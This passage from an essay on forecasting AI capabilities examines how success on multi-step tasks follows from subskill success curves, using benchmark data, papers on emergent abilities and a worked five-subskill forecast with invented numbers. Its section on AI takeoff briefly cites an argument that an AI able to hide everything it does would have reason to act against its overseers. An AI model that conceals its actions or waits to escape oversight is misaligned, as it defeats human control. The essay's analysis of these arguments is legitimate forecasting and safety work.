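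Averaging the logarithms of the pass rates gives much more weight to hard problems than averaging the pass rates themselves. If a model solves one problem 1% of the time and another 81% of the time, its average pass rate is 41%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to a rate of 9%. Logarithms suit the product rule because multiplying probabilities means adding their logarithms. But they restrict the forecast to problems that every model solves at least once in a large sample, so the method couldn't have predicted when a model would first solve a problem that all the smaller ones had failed.

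Apple researchers later tested the straight line on a wider range of tasks. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, ran 130 training experiments, with models of up to 17 billion parameters, and evaluated them on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, common sense, mathematics and programming. They first tried a plain power law for accuracy, but rejected it because it can't curve upwards at low compute as some of the scores did. They then fitted

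−ln(accuracy) = A/C^a

to each benchmark, after rescaling multiple-choice scores so that random guessing counts as zero. To test the formula, they fitted it to models trained with up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP and predicted the accuracy of models with up to 6.7 times as much compute. The average error was 2.0 percentage points. A broken power law, whose slope can change at one point, had an average error of 2.5 points even though it has six adjustable constants instead of two.

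Each formula gave the better prediction on six of the twelve benchmarks. On GSM8K, the school mathematics benchmark, the simple formula's prediction was off by 5.6 points and the broken power law's by 8.1. The simple formula is attractive mainly because it predicts about as well with four fewer constants.

This is good evidence that the line is close to straight for whole benchmarks, but weaker evidence about subskills. For their logistic comparison, Krajewski and colleagues predicted a model's loss from its compute and then its accuracy from the loss, which combined the errors of two fits. They did not fit a logistic curve directly to log-compute. They also left out models that scored less than 5 percentage points above chance because those results are noisy, but logistic and power-law curves differ most in that range. A benchmark average can also follow a curve that none of its individual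 questions follow.

Krajewski and colleagues offer no mechanism for the power law and warn that performance on composite tasks can rise in steps. They found that extrapolation is reliable only above a certain amount of compute. This threshold varies with the task and the training data. Models trained only on C4, a collection of web text, scored no better than chance on code and mathematics.

The column headings in the paper's table of constants are wrong. The printed values make sense as e^(−a) and ln A, and this reading agrees with a separate fit that uses model size and the amount of data. The fitted decay exponents then range from about 0.13 for WebQS, a set of factual questions, to 0.37 for GSM8K. If subskills had exponents in this range, doubling their number would require between 6 and 200 times as much compute.

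The exponent can vary this much even for a single benchmark. In *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) fitted a similar curve, with an added ceiling, to the GSM8K results of the Pythia models (14 million to 12 billion parameters). With one attempt at each problem, the exponent was 0.12, about a third of Krajewski and colleagues' value. At that exponent, doubling k would take about 300 times as much compute. The two groups used different training data and different formulas, so neither value is a fixed property of school mathematics. Both values are also benchmark averages, so individual subskills probably have larger exponents.

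Goodness of fit rarely identifies the shape of the curve. In ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026), AI agents worked on 134 long tasks for at least 12 hours each, and the researchers fitted several curves to the average score against the logarithm of working time. The logistic curve had a typical error of 0.390 points on a 100-point scale, the normal curve 0.398 and the Gompertz curve 0.402. These S-shaped curves all fitted clearly better than a straight line, which had an error of 0.717, but their errors were too similar to show which one was right. Over a shorter range, it may not even be possible to tell an S-shaped curve from a straight line. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* found that a logistic curve and a straight line both fitted its reinforcement-learning scores well.

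A forecast for a composite task should therefore allow for more than one shape of subskill curve. In the two-decade example, requiring ten subskills multiplies the compute needed for 50% success by 15 to 31, depending on the shape. This range is fairly narrow compared with the effect of an uncertain exponent. The predicted gain in steepness is much less certain, from zero for power-law subskills to 76% for normal ones.

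### Ceilings multiply too

Under all three shapes, a large enough model never fails at a subskill. If success at each subskill instead levels off at some ceiling c below 100%, success at a composite task with k subskills levels off at c^k. With a ceiling of 97% and twenty subskills, that limit is 0.97²⁰, or about 54%. More compute doesn't raise it unless the training recipe or the way the model is used changes.

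The logarithmic rule for the delay also fails when subskill success has a ceiling c. The composite task can never reach 50% if k is larger than about 0.69/(1 − c), which means 23 or more subskills when the ceiling is 97%, and 69 or more when it is 99%. With slightly fewer subskills, the task can still reach 50%, but the delay is much longer than the logarithmic rule predicts.

Power-law subskills show by how much. Adding a ceiling to their formula gives

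−ln p = A/C^a + E, where E = −ln c

Having k subskills multiplies both terms on the right by k. For twenty subskills with a ceiling of 97%, the midpoint comes 5.1/a later in ln C than a single subskill's, compared with 3.0/a without a ceiling. The curve also rises less steeply, because c^k multiplies all of it. Its steepest slope is 56% of a single subskill's. On the plot of ln(−ln P), a ceiling flattens the right-hand end, which gives the convex shape that makes a composite task's success curve more gradual.

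Some ceilings on benchmark scores do not compound in this way. If 3% of the questions have a wrong answer in the key, a perfect model scores 97%, however many steps each question requires. But if a model unavoidably slips on 3% of its steps, its risk of failing a question grows with the number of steps. A measured ceiling on the whole task can come from either cause, so dividing it evenly among the subskills may exaggerate how unreliable they are.

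Ceilings are also hard to estimate before a model gets close to them. Van Adrichem and colleagues allow for one in their formula for benchmark accuracy, and Krajewski and colleagues tried adding one to theirs. The fitted ceiling stayed at 100% for seven of the twelve benchmarks. It was 90% for PIQA, a test of everyday physical knowledge, and including it reduced the prediction error from 1.5 points to 0.2. But the fit also gave a ceiling of 51% for WebQS, which the researchers thought was unlikely to be correct because no model in the fit had come close to a perfect score.

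The predicted ceiling can depend as much on the choice of formula as on the data. Khatri and colleagues fitted a power law to reinforcement-learning results from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours and got a predicted ceiling of 100%. Starting the fit at 5,000 GPU-hours lowered the prediction to 74%. The actual curve levelled off near 65%, close to the ceiling from their S-shaped fit.

On GSM8K, Schaeffer and colleagues' fit to the Pythia models implies a ceiling of roughly 14% on the success rate for a single attempt, while Krajewski and colleagues' fit to their own models implies a ceiling of 100%. The Pythia ceiling disappears when a model gets about a hundred attempts at each problem and needs only one success. The ceiling therefore limits how reliably those models solve the problems, and doesn't show that most of the problems are beyond them.

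Even small errors in the subskill ceiling matter for composite tasks. A task that needs twenty subskills levels off at 54% if each subskill levels off at 97%, and at 82% if each levels off at 99%, although the two subskill curves look almost alike on a chart.

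## Forecasting a task whose subskills mature at different times

Subskills rarely improve at the same time. A model might write grammatical sentences at one compute budget, write working code at a hundred times that budget, and judge its own results well only at a much larger budget still. The product rule still applies to a task that needs all three, but the shape of the composite curve depends on how far apart the subskills mature as well as on how many there are.

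### Growth exponents add

Give each subskill its own logistic curve Fᵢ, with its own midpoint and width sᵢ. The logarithm of the composite task's success rate is the sum of the logarithms of the subskills' success rates, so its slope is the sum of their slopes. A logistic subskill has a slope of (1 − Fᵢ)/sᵢ, which gives

growth exponent = (1 − F₁)/s₁ + (1 − F₂)/s₂ + … + (1 − Fₖ)/sₖ

The chance of failing at subskill i is 1 − Fᵢ, so when all the widths are equal, the growth exponent is the average number of subskills that fail per attempt, divided by s.

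Suppose a task needs six subskills of equal width s. The model succeeds at three of them 99% of the time, at one 80% of the time and at two only 10% of the time. On average 2.03 subskills fail per attempt, so the growth exponent is about 2/s, and the whole task succeeds 0.8% of the time. Adding enough compute to bring the two weak subskills to 90% multiplies the odds of success at every subskill by 81. An average of 0.2 subskills then fail per attempt, and the task succeeds 81% of the time. The exponent drops to 0.2/s because subskills that the model has already acquired contribute almost nothing to growth.

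The same formula settles which spacing makes the steepest curve. For a given success rate P on the whole task, the average number of failures is highest when all k subskills are equally reliable, by the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. It is lowest when a single subskill causes all the failures. With equal widths, therefore,

(1 − P)/s ≤ growth exponent ≤ k(1 − P^(1/k))/s

The composite task's exponent is at least that of a single subskill at the same success rate, and at most that of k subskills with one shared midpoint. For a ten-subskill task at 50% success, the exponent is between 0.50/s and 0.67/s. Spreading out the midpoints can remove the steepness gained by multiplying logistic curves, but it can't make the composite curve more gradual than a single subskill's.

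If the subskills' curves differ in width, each failure on a subskill with half the width counts twice as much. If the widest subskill matures last, the composite curve can be as gradual as that subskill's curve. Growth exponents add for curves of any shape, although the form of each term depends on the shape. If the subskills follow power laws with the same decay exponent, their product has the same shape as the individual curves, so the spacing of the midpoints doesn't affect its steepness.

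### One late subskill

Ten logistic subskills with the same midpoint give a curve with a steepness of 0.35/s. If one subskill lags the rest by 4s (55 times as much compute when s = 1), the composite task reaches 50% only 0.27s after that subskill does, and its steepness falls to 0.28/s, close to the 0.25/s of a single subskill.

| Lag of the tenth subskill | Composite midpoint, counted from the midpoint of the nine | Distance beyond the late subskill's midpoint | Steepness | Rise from 10% to 90% |
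|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.63 s | 2.63 s | 0.350/s | 3.20 s |
| 2 s | 3.09 s | 1.09 s | 0.335/s | 3.30 s |
| 4 s | 4.27 s | 0.27 s | 0.282/s | 3.79 s |
| 8 s | 8.01 s | 0.01 s | 0.251/s | 4.37 s |

A composite task's success curve is steepest when the task requires many subskills that mature together. If one subskill matures much later than the rest, the composite curve nearly matches that subskill's curve, even if the task requires ten subskills.

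How late the last subskill must mature to be the main limit on the task depends on how many subskills matured before it. If nine subskills lead the last one by 4s, all nine succeed 85% of the time when the last one reaches its midpoint, so the last one is the main limit. A hundred subskills with the same lead would all succeed only 16% of the time at that point, and they would limit the task more than the last one does. The lead, measured in units of s, has to exceed the logarithm of the number of early subskills by a comfortable margin.

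The bottom of the curve keeps more of its abruptness. With a lag of 4s, the task takes 2.85s to go from 1% to 50% success, compared with 4.6s for a single subskill and 2.1s for ten equal ones. The climb is faster than for a single subskill because the nine early subskills are still becoming reliable during it.

### The missing-piece argument

The idea that one late subskill can hold back a task resembles an old argument about AI takeoff, the period in which AI would go from limited uses to transforming the world. *Missing gear for intelligence*, a wiki page that collects versions of the argument, defines it as the idea that the last piece of an AI's development could be small and still cause a discontinuity. A "secret sauce", by contrast, would be a large conceptual breakthrough just before the end. The page also quotes an analogy from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long argued that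 takeoff could be very fast. He says that removing a few simple gears that make up 2% of a machine's mass can reduce its performance by far more than 2%. His human example is feral children, who have ordinary brains but lack what other children learn from the people around them.

The version closest to a composite task appears in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). It suggests that human intelligence may have required many factors, all of which had to be good enough before the whole could work. AI systems might lag behind early humans in one last factor, such as long-term memory, and improve sharply in practice once it is good enough. The main evidence is a comparison with chimpanzees, whose brains have the same large-scale parts as human brains and are three or four times smaller.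 The brains of human ancestors grew gradually, but only humans have travelled to the moon.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in the essay *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) that a slightly worse AI would precede an incredibly intelligent one and would already have almost as much effect on the world. In a 2021 debate with Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that an AI with 19 of 20 critical insights need not have 95% of the ability of an AI with all 20. He asked where one could find the cryptocurrency that, a year before Bitcoin, had nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. He also cited AlphaGo, which beat the world's best Go players. It added only a little to earlier AI technology but broke the trend in playing strength.

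On this narrow point, the product rule supports Yudkowsky. Suppose a task needs 20 subskills, and a model succeeds 95% of the time at 19 of them but only 1% of the time at the last. It will complete the task in 0.4% of attempts. Once the last subskill also reaches 95%, that rises to 36%. Anyone who judged the first model by the share of subskills it had mastered would badly overestimate its chance of completing the task.

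But the product rule does not turn gradual progress on the last piece into a jump. Let Q be the probability that the model succeeds at all the other subskills. Then

P = Q × F_last

Each percentage point gained on the last subskill adds Q percentage points to the task's success rate, and Q is never more than one. The task can improve faster than this only if other subskills are also still improving. If the last subskill needs two decades of compute (a 100-fold increase) to go from 10% to 90%, as in the earlier worked example, the climb takes almost three years at Epoch AI's rate of 0.7 decades a year. For it to take only three months, the last subskill would have to make the same climb with about 50% more compute.

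The last subskill may also arrive all at once. A developer could supply it with a new algorithm or tool, using no extra compute, and the task's success rate would then jump from near zero to Q times the success rate of the new subskill. The jump is large only if the other subskills are already very reliable. If there are 19 others, each at 95%, a perfect last subskill lifts the task from zero to 38%, but if each is at 80%, it lifts the task to only 1.4%, which most people would not notice.

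Researchers can measure Q before the last subskill has matured by giving the model a correct version of whatever it can't yet do and testing the rest. Wang and colleagues did something similar with their invented algebras when they supplied the correct result of each previous step.

A success curve can also rise abruptly because success is defined by a threshold. Celis, Huang and Vishnoi (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI-Human Integration in Work*, model a job as a set of tasks that draw on skills, and split each skill into deciding what to do and carrying it out. A worker, human or AI, succeeds at the job if the combined error rate stays below a threshold. They prove that near a critical value, a small rise in average decision-making ability can sharply increase the chance of job success. Unlike the product rule, their main application averages the errors, so a strong subskill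 can make up for a weak one. The rise is sharper when performance varies less at random. Without any random variation, success would switch from 0 to 1 at a single level of ability, like a subskill with a very small width.

The product rule leaves out two other parts of the takeoff argument. The first is feedback, in which AI systems improve AI systems. Yudkowsky compares this to a nuclear pile, where raising the average number of new neutrons per neutron from 0.999 to 1.001 turns a reaction that dies out into one that grows without limit. The second is that the consequences of success may jump even when success rates don't. In Yudkowsky's example, an AI that can hide 95% of what it does has reason to wait, while one that can hide everything has reason to act.

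### Three replies to the argument

While a machine still lacks some of the subskills a task requires, people can supply them. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, makes this point in its review *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, in response to what it calls the uneven-skills argument. According to that argument, a machine needs at least minimal ability on every dimension to replace a person, so by the time it qualifies it will be far better than people on some of them. For instance, by the time self-driving cars are safe enough for the road, they might be much better than human drivers at noticing bicycles, and cyclists' safety would then improve suddenly. AI Impacts objects that new technology can usually complement people before it replaces them. Drivers already let computers navigate, so the arrival of self-driving cars won't suddenly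 improve navigation.

In the example with one late subskill, if a person did the tenth subskill and always succeeded, the midpoint would move earlier, from 4.27s to 2.52s. By the time the AI alone could do the task half the time, the AI and the person together would already succeed 88% of the time. When the AI takes over the last subskill, the success rate hardly changes, but the task needs less human work, which can matter a great deal for cost and speed.

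Celis and colleagues model such combinations by pairing one worker's decision-making with another's execution, and find conditions under which the pair does much better than either alone. The evidence they cite from real workplaces is more mixed. AI help let customer-service agents resolve 14% more issues an hour, but a review of 106 experiments found that human-AI collaboration improved results in content creation and lagged in decision-making. Some abilities can't be shared at all. AI Impacts points out that a human driver can't use the speed of a computer that thinks fast but drives unsafely.

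The same reply applies to a whole economy. In a report on takeoff speeds for Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson (2023) tracks the share of cognitive tasks that AI could readily automate, weighted by economic value. His best guess is that going from 20% to 100% takes about 10,000 times as much effective compute, a measure that combines physical compute with the quality of the algorithms. In his simulations, the median time for this is about three years. AI changes the economy throughout that period because people continue to do the remaining tasks. Davidson notes that the model leaves out some kinds of discontinuity, so he adjusted his own estimates by eye to account for them.

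A second reply is that researchers can test the subskills separately. In the example with a lag of 4s, the late subskill reaches 1% success 2s before the composite task does. If s is 0.455 decades, as in the two-decade example, that gives 1.3 years of extra warning at Epoch AI's growth rate. More usefully, tests of the nine early subskills would show that only the late one was limiting the composite task. Separate testing works well when the last subskill improves with compute. It works less well when that subskill arrives in a step, because testing can show how large the jump would be but not when it will come.

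Developers can also track the subskills, and they have a reason to work on whichever one holds back a valuable task. AI Impacts argues from this incentive that economic value should rise more smoothly than technical performance. If guns became a hundred times more useful once bullets reached 500 metres a second, manufacturers would spend heavily to reach that speed, and the cost would absorb much of the gain. In a composite task, though, work on the late subskill moves its midpoint closer to the others, so the task becomes possible earlier and its success curve, if anything, gets steeper.

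Both replies assume that somebody knows which pieces the task requires. *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?* denies this for general intelligence, on the grounds that any of a dozen factors could turn out to be the missing piece and nobody knows how far current AI is from any threshold. *Missing gear for intelligence* leaves open whether AI Impacts' case against sharp thresholds requires people to know in advance where a threshold lies. It probably does, since investors can't direct money toward a threshold that nobody has located.

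This matters more for some tasks than others. A company that wants an AI to process insurance claims can write down most of the steps, because its employees already perform them. For a task no one has done before, the list of steps may be badly incomplete. AI Impacts' historical evidence helps a little, because it doesn't depend on such a list. The group had verified only about five technologies in which a single advance equaled more than ten years of earlier progress, not counting cases where a measure first rose from zero. On that basis, it considers a large discontinuity in AI unlikely, but calls the question open.

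### A forecast with five subskills

Suppose a developer wants to know when its models will be able to reproduce the main experiment of a published machine-learning paper without help. The five subskills and their numbers below are invented. The midpoints are base-10 logarithms of training compute in FLOP, and the widths are in decades. A width of 0.30 means that success rises from 10% to 90% over 1.3 decades.

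The logistic formula, with x = (log₁₀ C − midpoint)/width, gives each subskill's success rate at the compute levels of interest. Multiplying the rates in each column then gives the success rate of the whole task.

| Subskill | Midpoint | Width | At 10²⁷ FLOP | At 10²⁸ FLOP | At 10²⁹ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding the method | 26.0 | 0.40 | 92% | 99.3% | 99.9% |
| Writing the code | 26.8 | 0.35 | 64% | 97% | 99.8% |
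| Running it on a cluster | 27.2 | 0.30 | 34% | 94% | 99.8% |
| Finding and fixing faults | 27.8 | 0.40 | 12% | 62% | 95% |
| Judging whether the result matches | 28.6 | 0.30 | 0.5% | 12% | 79% |
| **Whole task** | | | **0.01%** | **6.7%** | **75%** |

The five subskills' average success rate rises from 41% at 10²⁷ FLOP to 73% at 10²⁸. Someone tracking only this average would see steady progress, with little sign that the task itself was about to go from almost never working to usually working.

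Summing over subskills gives a growth exponent of 3.9 at 10²⁷ FLOP, 1.8 at 10²⁸ and 0.36 at 10²⁹. (The sum uses widths in units of ln C, so widths in decades must first be multiplied by 2.303.) Success rises almost 600-fold from 10²⁷ to 10²⁸ FLOP, a gain of less than 7 percentage points. The next tenfold increase in compute raises it 11-fold, a gain of 68 points.

Next, we find the compute level at which the composite task reaches 50% success. There is no exact formula for unequal subskills like the one for equal subskills, but we can find the level quickly by trial and error or with a spreadsheet. Here it is 10^28.68, or about 4.7 × 10²⁸ FLOP, only 19% more than the last subskill needs to reach 50% by itself.

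Turning this into a date requires a starting level of compute and a growth rate. Epoch AI estimates that xAI trained Grok 4, released in July 2025, with about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the training compute of the developer's models starts there and grows fivefold a year, it passes 10²⁷ FLOP in December 2025, 10²⁸ in May 2027 and 10²⁹ in October 2028. The task reaches 50% success in May 2028. Epoch AI's 90% confidence interval for the growth rate is fourfold to sixfold a year. Fourfold growth moves the date to October 2028, and sixfold growth moves it to January 2028.

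The growth rate may not hold until then. Epoch AI has found that frontier training runs are getting about 1.4 times longer each year and will probably reach a practical limit of nine months around 2027. If they stopped getting longer in May 2027, growth would slow to about 3.6-fold a year and the forecast would move to August 2028. The leading companies' compute has also grown faster than the world's total, and Epoch AI expects their growth to depend more on overall chip production once they use a much larger share of it. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year. If growth slowed to that rate in May 2027, the task would reach 50% in January 2029.

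Better algorithms, by contrast, bring the date forward. Davidson's report assumes that software efficiency doubles about once a year, so the same physical compute yields twice as much effective compute. Combined with Epoch AI's growth rate for physical compute, this makes effective compute grow tenfold a year. If the five curves describe the training methods of July 2025, and better methods help every subskill equally, the date moves to July 2027. In this example, the software assumption affects the date more than any of the hardware uncertainties.

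Some errors in the subskill curves also matter more than others. An error in one subskill's midpoint moves the composite midpoint by a fraction of that error, equal to the subskill's share of the growth exponent at 50% success. The share is 83% for judging the result, 14% for finding faults, and about 2% for the other three combined. An error of 0.3 decades would therefore move the date by about four months if it were in the midpoint for judging results, and by three weeks if it were in the midpoint for finding faults.

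The success curve for the late subskill, judging the result, matters most to the forecast and is the hardest to measure. At 10²⁷ FLOP, the models judge the result correctly only about once in 200 attempts, too rarely to show when their success rate will climb. They are much better at understanding the method, which is easy to measure but has almost no effect on the forecast date. Researchers with a limited testing budget would do best to spend most of it on the late subskill, supplying correct results for the other steps so that earlier failures don't hide what the model can do.

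The effect of leaving a subskill off the list varies just as much from one subskill to another. Omitting "understanding the method" moves the forecast by less than a day, while omitting "finding and fixing faults" makes it about five weeks too early. Omitting "judging whether the result matches" raises the predicted success rate at 10²⁸ FLOP from 6.7% to 56% and moves the predicted date from May 2028 to April 2027, which is 13 months too early.

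Leaving a subskill off the list makes the product of the success rates larger, so an incomplete list always makes the forecast too optimistic if the rest of it is right. Correlated failures can make the forecast too pessimistic. But a forecaster who suspects that the list is incomplete should put more weight on later dates and look hardest for subskills that even the largest models can't yet perform.

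## From a success curve to a benchmark score

A success curve shows probabilities, while a benchmark score is the share of a limited set of questions that a model got right. A published plot usually shows this share for only a handful of models, and it can make a gradual rise look like a jump or hide a steep rise.

### The lowest score a test can show

On a test of n questions, the lowest score above zero is 1/n, or 0.5% for 200 questions. A model with a true success rate of 0.5% has a 37% chance of scoring zero on that test. It needs a true rate of about 3/n, here 1.5%, to have a 95% chance of getting at least one question right.

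A small test therefore does not show the left end of the success curve. If every question requires one logistic subskill of width *s*, log-compute must increase by 5.3*s* to raise the success rate from 0.5% to 50%. If every question requires ten such subskills with the same midpoint, the increase is 2.3*s*.

| Questions on the test | Lowest score above zero | Rise from there to 50%, one subskill | Rise from there to 50%, ten subskills |
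|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2% | 3.9 s | 1.9 s |
| 200 | 0.5% | 5.3 s | 2.3 s |
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 6.9 s | 2.6 s |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 9.2 s | 3.0 s |

Adding questions gives much less extra warning for composite tasks than for one-subskill tasks. Going from 200 questions to 10,000 reveals the start of a one-subskill curve 3.9 s earlier, but the start of a ten-subskill curve only 0.8 s earlier. In the two-decade example, at Epoch AI's growth rate, this gives two and a half years of extra warning for the one-subskill task and six months for the ten-subskill task. With power-law subskills, the visible rise is equally long for every k, because increasing k only shifts the curve.

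### Averaging over unequal questions

The questions on a benchmark differ in how many subskills they need and how hard those subskills are, and averaging over them widens the curve. Suppose all subskills follow the same logistic curve, and a third of the questions need one subskill, a third need ten and a third need a hundred. The success rate rises from 10% to 90% over 3.1 to 4.4 s, depending on the group, while the average score makes the same rise over 6.6 s. The steepest slope of the average score is 0.16/s, compared with 0.25/s for a single subskill.

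We can treat each curve as the distribution of a random threshold. If the questions differ only in their midpoints, the variance of the benchmark's curve is then the variance of one question's curve plus the variance of the midpoints. In the two-decade example, one question's curve has a standard deviation of 0.83 decades with one subskill and 0.60 with ten, which is 27% narrower. If the midpoints have a standard deviation of one decade, the benchmark's curve has a standard deviation of 1.30 decades with one subskill per question and 1.17 with ten, which is only 10% narrower.

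An average of several curves can't be steeper than the steepest of them. A sharp rise in a benchmark score, if real, therefore means that many questions became solvable at about the same amount of compute.

Krajewski and colleagues warn that this makes a benchmark's trend depend heavily on its mix of questions. One remedy is to forecast each question separately and then average the forecasts. *Predicting Emergent Abilities with Infinite Resolution Evaluation* did this for a model with 2.4 billion parameters, using smaller models and sampling answers until one succeeded. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, 5.99% of the model's attempts succeeded. A single curve fitted to the average had predicted 6.55%, while the separate curves, averaged together, had predicted 5.987%. The separate curves came closer in three of four comparisons. They did worse on a test of naming films from emojis, predicting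 0.31% when the true rate was 0.26%.

### Guessing

A model that knows nothing scores about 25% on questions with four options. If it can truly solve a question with probability P and guesses otherwise, its expected score is

score = g + (1 − g)P

where g is the chance of guessing right. With four options, this squeezes the whole success curve into the range from 25% to 100%, which makes it a quarter less steep.

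The floor also hides the start of the curve, because small gains are hard to distinguish from lucky guesses. On 200 four-option questions, the standard error near the floor is 3.1 percentage points, so P has to reach about 8% before the expected score is two standard errors above guessing. P then rises from 8% to 50% over 2.4 s with one subskill and 1.4 s with ten. Detecting a P of 1% by the same standard would require about 13,000 questions. If the questions were open-ended and guessing never worked, 300 would give a 95% chance of seeing at least one success at P = 1%.

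Krajewski and colleagues estimated the floor by averaging the scores of ten tiny models, each trained with less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, and then solved the equation above for P. This moves the floor to zero but also magnifies the noise, by a third with four answer options.

### Gaps between models

Many of the best-known jumps come from model families with few large models. According to Wei and colleagues' survey, the largest GPT-3 model used 14 times as much training compute as the second largest, and the ratios for DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla families are 43 and 66. In the two-decade example, a 66-fold increase in compute can raise success on a single logistic subskill from 12% to 88%, and on a ten-subskill task from 0.5% to 88%. With no model in between, either rise would look like a jump on the plot.

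Jason Wei, the survey's lead author, answered this point in a later blog post, *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities*. He accepts that a dense enough series of models might show a smooth improvement, but argues that nobody could have predicted the rise by extrapolating the flat scores before it. That is true of the scores alone, although other measurements on the same models may still help predict the rise.

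Most plots also show only one training run per model size. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* trained small models on counting and addition from hundreds of random starting points, or seeds. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned to handle longer problems than those in training and one that had not. Plotting a single run at each size could produce a smooth curve with one seed and an abrupt one with another. The average over all seeds rose much more gradually. A jump on an ordinary plot can therefore mean that one run happened to land in the successful cluster.

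### The GPT-3 arithmetic experiments

In 2023, *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* combined the effects of scoring and small tests into one explanation of the published jumps. It uses the power-law curve for the probability p of one correct token, with the number of model parameters in place of compute. If an answer has L tokens and all of them must be right,

accuracy ≈ p^L

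The answer length L corresponds to k. The token edit distance, which is the number of token changes, additions or deletions needed to correct the answer, changes more gradually than accuracy. Its expected value is about L(1 − p). For a five-token answer, raising p from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts the average number of wrong tokens from 2.5 to 1 and raises accuracy from 3% to 33%. Below p = 0.5, accuracy is close to zero, but the edit distance still falls as p rises.

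Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo tested this on four models of the GPT-3 family, with 350 million to 175 billion parameters. The models multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers, after seeing two worked examples. On answers of four or five digits, accuracy stayed flat and then rose suddenly as model size increased, while edit distance, computed from the same outputs, improved smoothly. When the researchers generated more test questions, every model, including the smallest, scored above chance, which showed that the zeros on the earlier plots had come from tests that were too small.

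Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as the answers got longer, as the product rule predicts. However, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo call the independence assumption untrue, and they acknowledge in their appendix that the error rate varies between tokens and that the approximation behind their final formula is not rigorous. According to *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models* (2025), the rule should work best for tasks in which each part of the output can be computed separately, such as replacing every letter of a text by a fixed rule. It fits addition less well because a missed carry affects the next digit.

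In this model, a longer answer shifts the power-law curve without changing its shape. Accuracy appears to rise sharply because the rise starts late, close to the largest models available, and because only four models cover a 500-fold range of sizes.

The rest of the evidence is broader but less direct. BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks for testing language models, has 39 preferred scoring methods, at most five of which showed possible jumps. Two methods accounted for more than 92% of the jumps in a list that Wei had labelled by hand. One requires an exact match with the target text, and the other gives credit only if the right option has the highest probability. For Google's LaMDA models, the jumps on multiple-choice tasks disappeared under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the probabilities.

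Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo also created a jump on purpose. They trained small networks to recognise handwritten characters, and accuracy on single characters rose gradually with network size. They then turned this into a composite task with k = 3 by counting a success only if the network got three characters in a row right, and the resulting curve resembled a published jump.

### A Korean benchmark with marked steps

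Arithmetic answers show which digits are wrong, but not where the reasoning failed. *Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (Son, Ko and Choi, 2025) introduces a benchmark that records where the reasoning failed. It has 50 questions about dates, each with a five-step solution, and 50 about zodiac signs, with solutions of up to seven steps. A date question might mention a Korean holiday and a phrase such as "the day before yesterday", and ask for the matching date in the lunar calendar. The zodiac questions also require knowledge of Korean age-counting and polite speech.

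The researchers plotted 19 models against training compute. Scores stayed near zero up to a threshold and then rose sharply, although even the best model, OpenAI's o1, averaged only 45%. (The paper puts the threshold at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, with the rise beginning at a model of 14 billion parameters. By the paper's own formula for compute, that model would have needed about 240 trillion tokens of training text, so the printed figure is probably much too high.)

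Another model, GPT-4o, compared each answer with a worked solution and marked the step where the answer went wrong. Son and colleagues then set aside the five best models and fitted a straight line to the other models' accuracy at each step. The lines predicted the five best models' accuracy well at every intermediate step but not at the last. Since the last step of a zodiac question is a simple division, the researchers doubt that the models suddenly acquired a new ability. They suggest that errors accumulated over the steps.

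The result supports gradual progress on the steps, but it is weaker evidence for compounding than it looks. If accuracy at a step means that nothing has gone wrong so far, compounding should bend the curves a little more at each step. Suppose weaker models succeed at each step 60% of the time and stronger ones 90%. After six steps, 5% of the weaker models' answers and 53% of the stronger models' are still correct. After seven, the shares are 3% and 48%, so a straight line that works for the sixth step should come close for the seventh. If accuracy instead counts each step by itself, the last step should be as predictable as the others. Either way, an abrupt failure at the last step suggests that the step itself, or how GPT-4o marked it, also contributed.

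The sample is also small, with only 50 questions in each half, so one answer changes that half's score by two percentage points. The models come from different developers with different training recipes, so they differ in more than compute.

### What compounding leaves unexplained

Wei and colleagues had considered compounding in 2022. They agreed that exact-match scoring of long answers could hide gradual gains, but called this an incomplete explanation at best. Compounding can explain why final answers improve quickly once the intermediate steps are fairly reliable, but not why the steps rise above chance when they do. This objection is correct, because the product rule takes the subskills' midpoints as inputs and does not explain them.

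They also pointed to jumps on classification tasks, where the answer is a single choice and there is no string of tokens whose success rates multiply. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, Gopher and Chinchilla models with 7 billion parameters did no better than guessing, while the largest ones did much better. Word in Context tests whether a model can tell if a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 and Chinchilla models still scored at chance on it, and only Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, scored higher.

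Wei and colleagues also sorted 210 BIG-Bench tasks by whether they showed a jump. Tasks labelled as analogical reasoning, word meaning or truthfulness had the highest share of jumps, while arithmetic tasks had a relatively low share. Scores on many multi-step tasks didn't rise, even for the largest models. Compounding can explain these flat curves, since tasks with more steps start to improve later, but it doesn't obviously explain the jumps on word-meaning tasks.

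Part of the explanation is that multiple-choice scoring has its own threshold. A model gets full credit once it gives the right option even slightly more probability than any other. In Wei and colleagues' data, the average log-probabilities of right and wrong answers moved together at first, then separated at the scale where accuracy rose.

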